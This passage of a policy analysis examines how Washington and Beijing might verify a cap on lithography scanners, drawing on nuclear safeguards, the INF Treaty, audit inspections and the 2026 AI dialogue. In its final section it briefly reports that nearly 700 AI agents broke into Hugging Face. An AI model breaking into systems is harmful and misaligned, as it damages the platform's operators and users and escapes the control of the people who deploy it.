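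West Germany and its partners would not ratify the NPT until they knew what the inspections would involve. They and Euratom signed an agreement with the IAEA in April 1973, and it took effect in February 1977. It requires the IAEA to take account of how well Euratom's system works and to avoid needless duplication, but the agency can still make independent measurements. Japan had no regional inspectorate, and before it ratified the NPT in 1976 it insisted on terms no worse than Euratom's. South Korea and Taiwan might make the same demand if American or Chinese fabs got special treatment in a scanner agreement.

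### The price of a second inspector

Other states accepted Euratom and ABACC once the International Atomic Energy Agency, to which they belonged, could check the results. They did not insist on replacing the regional inspectors. A US–China inspectorate would probably need a similar outside check, because a joint report would not rule out a private deal between the two governments.

Using two inspectorates was expensive because Euratom and the IAEA spent years sending people to the same plants to do overlapping work. In 1992 they agreed on the New Partnership Approach, under which they shared equipment and laboratory analysis and divided more of the tasks. ABACC and the IAEA also share equipment, but ABACC prefers to have the first chance to resolve a discrepancy, which is not always easy to arrange. Each extra inspector in a fab would also be another person who might learn a trade secret.

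An outside body would not have to repeat everything, though. Suppose American and Chinese inspectors make 100 visits a year and have agreed to falsify ten of their reports. An auditor who repeats 20 visits, chosen at random, would include at least one of the ten with a probability of

1 − C(90, 20) ÷ C(100, 20) ≈ 90%.

If they had falsified only one report, the chance would be 20%. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that the auditor always notices a false report. On those assumptions, a fairly small audit could expose systematic collusion but would often miss a single false report. To find a fab that both governments had left off the list, the auditor would need something like an Additional Protocol, with the right to visit unlisted sites.

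Washington and Beijing might each ignore small breaches by the other to keep the agreement alive, which seems more likely than either hiding scanners for the other. Other countries might also object to what the two powers did openly, especially if the two powers set limits on someone else's machines.

### Whose consent would they need?

Most of the world's EUV machines are probably in Taiwan and South Korea, where neither Washington nor Beijing can send inspectors without permission. Machines in the United States and China are simpler to inspect, because each government can open the fabs on its own territory to inspectors. The rest of the supply chain would have to cooperate to different degrees.

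| Government | What it controls | What the agreement would need |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC's main fabs | Access and a list of machines |
| South Korea | Most Samsung and SK Hynix fabs | Access and a list of machines |
| Netherlands | ASML's exports, servicing and records | Licences that match the cap, and delivery records |
| Japan | Exports by Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron, and some advanced fabs | Matching licences, delivery records and access |
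| Germany | Exports of optics and lasers for EUV machines | Export rules that do not undercut the cap |

The INF Treaty offers a precedent for getting host countries to consent to inspections. The United States had stationed missiles in allied countries or planned to, and Soviet inspectors would have to visit the bases. In December 1987, three days after signing the treaty, the United States signed a separate agreement with Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany that allowed the inspections. The Soviet Union made similar arrangements with Czechoslovakia and East Germany. The precedent is limited because the superpowers owned the missiles and could promise to remove them, whereas the United States does not own TSMC's scanners and cannot promise that TSMC will buy no more.

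Supplier governments might not need to sign anything if they were willing to adjust their export rules. The United States could try to force them, since it claims authority over some foreign machines made with American technology. CNAS describes using this power against unwilling allies as "an extreme measure". It recommends bringing Germany and South Korea into the existing coordination with the Netherlands and Japan, because Germany makes essential optics and South Korea makes the memory that AI chips need. CNAS wants this coalition to deny China equipment, but a limit agreed with China would depend on much the same countries.

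Coercing a government would work less well for verification than for blocking exports. A government under pressure can refuse an export licence without cooperating further. Inspectors would need ASML's help for years to learn where each machine went, which parts ASML replaced and what happened to the old ones.

### Whose limit would the fabs count towards?

If each side counted only the machines on its own territory, the American total would be low. American companies such as Nvidia could keep ordering chips from TSMC, whose machines in Taiwan would be under no limit. Beijing would probably see this as a huge loophole. China's allowance would also have to cover the DUV scanners in the large memory fabs that two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, run there.

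If the American total included allied machines, it would be a better measure of what each side could obtain. But Washington would then be promising restraint by governments it does not control. If South Korea approved a new fab, the United States might be in breach without having done anything.

The INF negotiations faced this problem on a smaller scale. For several years Moscow insisted that British and French missiles count against the American total. Washington refused, and Moscow eventually dropped the demand. It could do so because the United States had far more weapons than its allies. US allies have far more EUV machines than the United States does, so the same concession by Beijing would leave out most of the machines it cared about.

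A separate limit for each place that hosts advanced fabs seems clearer. The United States and China would negotiate their own limits, and South Korea and others would accept theirs in parallel. The agreement would no longer be a two-power arrangement, and it would take longer to negotiate. The alternative is to limit only what the two governments control at home, which would leave out much of the world's capacity for making AI chips.

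### How could Taiwan take part?

Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would not sign a treaty that treated it as a state. Taipei would not accept its lithography machines being counted towards China's total, or allow Chinese officials to inspect TSMC as a domestic company. Beijing might object just as strongly if Taiwan's machines counted towards the American total.

The IAEA has worked around the same dispute for more than 50 years. It stopped recognising the government in Taipei in December 1971, but its inspectors continued to apply safeguards in Taiwan under agreements that also involve the United States. China has tolerated this arrangement since joining the agency in 1984. The IAEA's safeguards reports list "Taiwan, China" separately from the states. The World Trade Organization admitted Taiwan as a "separate customs territory" in 2002, weeks after China joined.

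A scanner agreement could similarly list Taiwan's fabs in an annex on "participating chipmaking locations", without calling any location a state. Taipei could accept the inspections through the unofficial offices that already handle its agreements with Washington. The inspectors could come from third countries and give both powers the same short report.

Taiwan's nuclear precedent is encouraging, but that case was easier in two respects. First, Washington had supplied much of Taiwan's nuclear technology and had great influence over its programme, whereas TSMC's fabs are central to Taiwan's economy. Second, the IAEA looks for diversion of nuclear material, which Beijing also has an interest in preventing, and does not cap the size of Taiwan's nuclear industry. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's dependence on their chips makes an attack less likely, so they might see a cap negotiated by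 Washington and Beijing as a threat to their security.

Chinese military planners would learn little from a list of machines, since the locations of TSMC's fabs are public. Floor plans and details of power supplies would be more sensitive, but the inspectors would not need to pass them on.

### What would other governments want?

Nobody has asked these governments to respond to a real proposal, so we have to infer their positions from their interests. The Netherlands and Japan would want to know who would bear the financial losses. CNAS acknowledges that under tighter export controls the allied equipment makers would lose sales while American chipmakers and AI companies gained from weaker Chinese competition. It thinks the allies should accept this cost. The Dutch government might prefer a negotiated cap to a complete ban on DUV sales, because ASML could keep servicing the machines China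 was permitted to have. It would be less pleased if the cap also reduced sales to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, which buy the most expensive machines.

South Korea would want its companies' fabs in China to keep running and would resist a limit that froze its position behind Taiwan. Japan is trying to return to advanced chipmaking through Rapidus, which received its first EUV machine in December 2024. A freeze at existing numbers would suit countries that already have their fabs much better than those still building them. India, which is only beginning to build large chip plants, might ask for room to grow before it has any plan to buy EUV machines.

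Countries without advanced fabs could see the arrangement as a cartel, because two rich powers would decide how many of the world's best chipmaking machines could operate, and everyone else might pay more for chips. Argentina, Brazil and China made a similar complaint about the NPT for decades. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the partial test ban in 1963, China called it a fraud meant to preserve their nuclear monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the following year.

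Washington and Beijing could partly answer other states' distrust by pointing out that a scanner cap would bind the two strongest AI powers first, whereas the NPT put no numerical limit on the nuclear-armed states. Countries without fabs would also benefit if a slower race reduced the risk of an AI disaster. They would accept this argument only if they believed the cap was real, and they would probably also want assurance that they could still buy chips for hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses.

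### Observers, auditors, published totals and later members

The simplest remedy is to let other countries send observers. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state that requests a challenge inspection send an observer if the inspected state agrees. Dutch or Korean observers could see whether inspectors followed the agreed procedure and whether the hosts obstructed them. But observers without instruments or access to the register could not check most of what they were told.

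Published findings would reach more countries at little extra cost. Under New START, the US State Department regularly published each side's total numbers of warheads and launchers without revealing what was at each base. Washington and Beijing could publish the number of scanners of each type, the number of visits and the number of unresolved anomalies. Companies would object less to publishing these totals than to publishing a list of machines at each fab. The totals would not help much against collusion, though, because the two governments would choose the numbers.

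A third-party auditor, like the IAEA in Brazil and Germany, would give outsiders the best reason to trust the results. It would need its own tag readers, the right to choose which visits to repeat, and the authority to report a discrepancy without a vote by Washington and Beijing. The IAEA has no mandate for this work and little expertise in lithography, so governments would have to create a new body or give the job to a group of countries. Inspectors from countries without advanced fabs would have less commercial use for what they saw but would need more training. ASML's engineers know the machines best, but ASML has a financial interest in the result.

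The auditor also makes most sense in Taiwan and South Korea, where direct inspection is hardest. Its staff could count the machines there, which would keep Chinese officials out of TSMC's fabs without asking Beijing to accept an American count. American and Chinese inspectors would visit fabs in each other's countries, and the auditor would repeat a sample of those visits.

Letting other states join later would address the complaint about a cartel more directly. Euratom grew from six members to 28 before Britain left, whereas ABACC has remained closed to other countries. Argentina and Brazil could keep ABACC to themselves because no neighbour had an enrichment plant that affected the balance between them, but the United States and China could not ignore South Korea or Japan.

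Terms for newcomers would be difficult to set. If each new member received its own allowance of machines, the worldwide total would rise whenever a country joined. If newcomers had to share the existing total, current owners would need to give up machines. A country that could join only with an allowance of zero would be accepting the unequal position that Argentina and Brazil had refused in the NPT. One compromise would be to let a newcomer operate a few machines under full inspection, with any increase subject to the same formula that applied to the United States and China.

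## What first steps could Washington and Beijing take?

By late November 2026, Washington and Beijing had announced no agreement on lithography scanners. They had agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But the two countries have let each other's specialists into sensitive places before, and those cases suggest possible first steps.

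### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese trade negotiators discussed AI in New York on 20 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Five days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), also includes a communication channel for AI incidents and a promise of another exchange by November. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and China's foreign ministry calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

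Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on the plans in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would also set up a direct line for reporting serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list these work areas. Neither government had said who would staff the line, what counts as an incident, or what should happen after an alert.

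It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, so the presidents' conversation may have taken its place.

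Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor Bessent's list of topics mentions chips, scanners or inspection. Three days before the summit, however, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The presidents may have discussed the dispute in private, but there is no sign that they discussed opening a fab to inspectors.

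The incident line could still be useful practice. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thinks both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other and assign technical staff (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). A register of scanners would need much the same arrangements. The line would not test whether either government tells the truth, though, because each would report only what it chose to.

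### American inspectors in China

The end-use check is the closest thing to a scanner inspection that China already allows. US Commerce Department officers visit companies that have bought controlled American goods, to confirm that the goods are where the buyer said and that the buyer is using them as declared. A 2004 understanding allows these visits in China, but China's commerce ministry arranges them and sends its own officials along.

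The checks depend on Chinese cooperation, which has been inconsistent. After a long period with few or no visits during the pandemic, the US Commerce Department announced a timetable in October 2022. If a government prevented a check for 60 days, the department would put the company on a list of unverified buyers, which makes American goods harder to get. After another 60 days, it would start moving the company to a blacklist that cuts off most American goods. By mid-December, about two dozen Chinese companies had passed their checks and come off the first list.

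The Chinese government gave in to a similar threat over inspections of accounting firms. American law requires a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect the auditors of every company listed on an American stock exchange. China kept the board out for more than a decade, citing sovereignty and state secrets, and a trial inspection in 2016–17 gave the board too little access. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if the board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. The law threatened around 200 Chinese companies, and in August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement on inspections.

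The board could choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and question staff. Inspectors could view some sensitive information but not copy it. The two governments described the terms differently. Chinese regulators said that the papers would pass through them and that they would take part in the interviews. They also stressed that either side could inspect firms in the other's territory, although all the inspections reported so far seem to be American.

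More than 30 inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms. In December 2022 the board declared that it had full access, and the following May it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight. This is good evidence that China can accept intrusive inspection when refusing is expensive. It is weaker evidence that China would allow inspection of secrets it considers vital, because two weeks before the agreement five large state-owned companies had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, perhaps to keep inspectors from seeing their papers.

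Both arrangements mainly serve the United States, which had leverage because Chinese companies wanted American goods or investors. Washington has less leverage over scanners, since it already tries to deny China the best ones. It could instead offer incentives, such as guaranteed maintenance for the machines China has. Beijing would also expect to send inspectors to American fabs, which neither arrangement has required in practice.

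### The laboratory exchanges

From about 1994, scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked on more equal terms with their Chinese counterpart, the China Academy of Engineering Physics. They kept to unclassified subjects such as verifying a test ban and accounting for nuclear material. In July 1998 the two sides demonstrated a joint system of locks, sensors, cameras and material accounts at a civilian institute in Beijing. The equipment was similar to what safeguards inspectors use, but the demonstration did not involve any inspections.

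The programme ended within a year. A US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that China had stolen American warhead designs, and treated contacts between the laboratories as a security risk. Los Alamos dismissed the scientist Wen Ho Lee that March. Prosecutors charged him with 59 offences but never with passing secrets to China, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information. Scholars at Stanford disputed much of the Cox report, and there seems to be no public evidence that the exchanges themselves leaked a weapon design.

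Even so, an accusation was enough to end them, because few politicians wanted to defend visits by Chinese weapons scientists while the press was full of spy stories. Cooperation on protecting nuclear material resumed some years later through civilian agencies, and in 2016 the two governments opened a training centre in Beijing. Visits by engineers to each other's fabs would be just as vulnerable to a scandal. They would be safer with written limits on each visit and records that both governments could show to a suspicious legislature.

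### Six steps towards a standing body

The sequence below is an inference from these cases and from Argentina and Brazil, and neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed it. Each step has some value even if the two governments never take the next one.

| Step | What it would reveal | Main cost | What would justify the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Which machines each side thinks matter | Specialists' time | Both sides classify the same sample machines alike |
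| Exchanged lists | Types of scanner and their sites | Exposure of restricted machines to sanctions | The lists fit what each side already knows |
| Expert visits to a neutral or older fab | Whether the checks work in practice | Travel, permits, a willing host | Inspectors identify the machines without seeing what the covers hide |
| Trial inspection of a working fab | Whether one fab matches its list | Lost production, some exposed secrets | Inspectors find a planted error and the host finds no serious leak |
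| Routine visits | Whether the listed fleets stay as declared | Secrets that add up over many visits | More anomalies than diplomats can handle |
| Standing body | Patterns across sites and years | Permanent staff, some loss of national control | |

Definitions should come first because they take few resources to draft and the Koreas showed what happens without them. Negotiators would have to decide whether to cover only EUV and immersion machines, how to treat an upgraded scanner, and at what point crated parts count as a scanner. They could test the rules by having US and Chinese teams separately classify the same 50 machines from identical files, including research tools and half-assembled machines. Any disagreement would show which rule needed rewriting, and neither side would have to disclose anything about its own fabs.

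The lists would be riskier for Beijing than for Washington, since a Chinese list could show American officials which fabs to sanction. The two governments could reduce this risk by exchanging the lists in sealed form. Each would run every entry, together with a long random number, through a mathematical function that produces a short code, and hand over only the codes. It could later open one entry by revealing the text and the random number. The other side would then recompute the code to check that the entry had not changed since the exchange. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a similar method for nuclear declarations in 2019.

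Once a list was open, each side could test it without visiting anything. Suppose China lists 300 scanners, and American intelligence already knows of 50 and finds 48 of them on the list. If those 50 are typical of the whole fleet, the true total is about

300 × 50 ÷ 48 ≈ 312.

If only 30 of the 50 were on the list, the estimate would be 500, and Washington would have good reason to demand an explanation before going further. The method probably underestimates the total, because American intelligence is also likely to have missed the machines that China hides from the list. But Washington can use it without revealing which 50 it knew about.

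The first visits could then be to a site with few secrets, as the Brazilian engineer's visit to Atucha was in 1973. A research fab in a third country might work, such as imec's in Belgium, if the Belgian government agreed. An older fab with immersion scanners would also suit both sides, since engineers in both countries know those machines. The visitors would practise reading serial numbers and tags, while the hosts practised covering whatever they didn't want seen. These visits wouldn't show whether either country was hiding scanners, just as the 1998 demonstration revealed nothing about China's plutonium.

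Washington and Beijing could first test verification with a trial inspection. Each country could offer three working fabs and let the other choose one. The host could put a wrong serial number on its list of machines to see whether the inspectors noticed. It could also send its own engineers along the inspectors' route beforehand and ask them what a competitor might learn.

Stopping production would cost something, but not a prohibitive amount. If a fab finishes 62 wafers an hour, each worth $10,000, a complete halt of four hours would delay about

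62 × 4 × $10,000 ≈ $2.5 million

of output. Restarting the machines might cost more. A company would accept this more readily if its government paid.

None of the first four steps requires a cap, so a president could exchange lists and allow a trial without promising to limit anything. That matters because Trump opposes, in words quoted by VOA, "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Routine visits would be harder to justify without a cap, because fabs would give up secrets year after year only to confirm a list. So the two governments would probably have to negotiate the cap before starting them.

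The standing body could start as a small office that keeps the register and answers questions about serial numbers. ABACC was also set up after the accounting rules, though inspections began only once it existed. Washington and Beijing would do better to see a year or two of ordinary mistakes before deciding how many staff the body needs.

### Why the steps might lead nowhere

A host could stage the early visits. It would naturally offer its tidiest fab. Chinese officials already accompany American officers on end-use checks. A staged visit can still show whether a tag reader works, but it provides little evidence of compliance. A government eager for good news might treat a successful trial as proof that the other side was honest. Letting inspectors choose the later sites would reduce that risk.

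Steps can also stall for reasons unrelated to inspection. The two militaries have discussed safety at sea under a 1998 agreement. China suspended those meetings in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024 (UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*). They are now held twice a year. A fab inspection would be an even more obvious thing to cancel, because the other side would gain more from it than from these meetings.

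Either government might also stop once it had what it wanted. After seeing China's list, Washington would have less reason to open an American fab to inspection. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear. Bessent warned that month that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). An official who believes that would find it hard to defend even a small step that might help China.

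Delay may be the most serious problem. Argentina and Brazil took 12 years to get from their first nuclear agreement to the first inspections. If China's domestic producer made 20 immersion scanners a year from 2027 and never expanded, it would have built 240 by the end of 2038. Chinese-owned fabs now have 300 to 350 from ASML. ASML's records would by then cover a much smaller share of the fleet, and someone might have found another way to make AI chips. This is a reason to exchange lists early, even sealed ones, while ASML's records can still confirm most of the entries.

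But politics took up most of those 12 years, and the technical work need not take nearly as long. China had refused American audit inspectors for over a decade, but they reached Hong Kong less than a month after the August 2022 agreement and finished their first round within three months. If both governments wanted to move quickly, the first four steps might take two or three years, though this is a guess and assumes that no dispute over Taiwan or export controls interrupts them.

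### Could a crisis speed things up?

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the usual example of a shock that made rivals cooperate. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline the following June and signed the partial test ban in August. An AI accident that frightened both governments might have a similar effect. This may already have happened in a milder form in 2026. In July nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and two months later the presidents agreed on the incident line. The timing suggests a connection, but the governments had other reasons to want a successful summit.

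Crises can just as easily cut contact. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary. The effect of a crisis would depend largely on whom people blamed. An accident that hurt both countries might bring them together, but an attack that seemed to come from one of them would rule out fab visits for a while.

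A frightened government would also want quick results. Limiting scanners would not stop a dangerous model that was already running, because existing chips would keep working for years. The first demands after an accident would probably concern AI companies and their data centres, and scanners would come up later, when negotiators asked how to make a pause last.

The hotline and the test ban also needed no inspectors on the other side's territory. In a crisis, the two governments could promise within weeks to open their fabs, but they could not agree on definitions or give people practice in the checks that quickly. The two Koreas made a similar promise at the end of 1991 and were still arguing about the notice period a year later. Definitions and practice visits take little enough effort to prepare beforehand, and engineers could do most of that work before the presidents agree on a limit.
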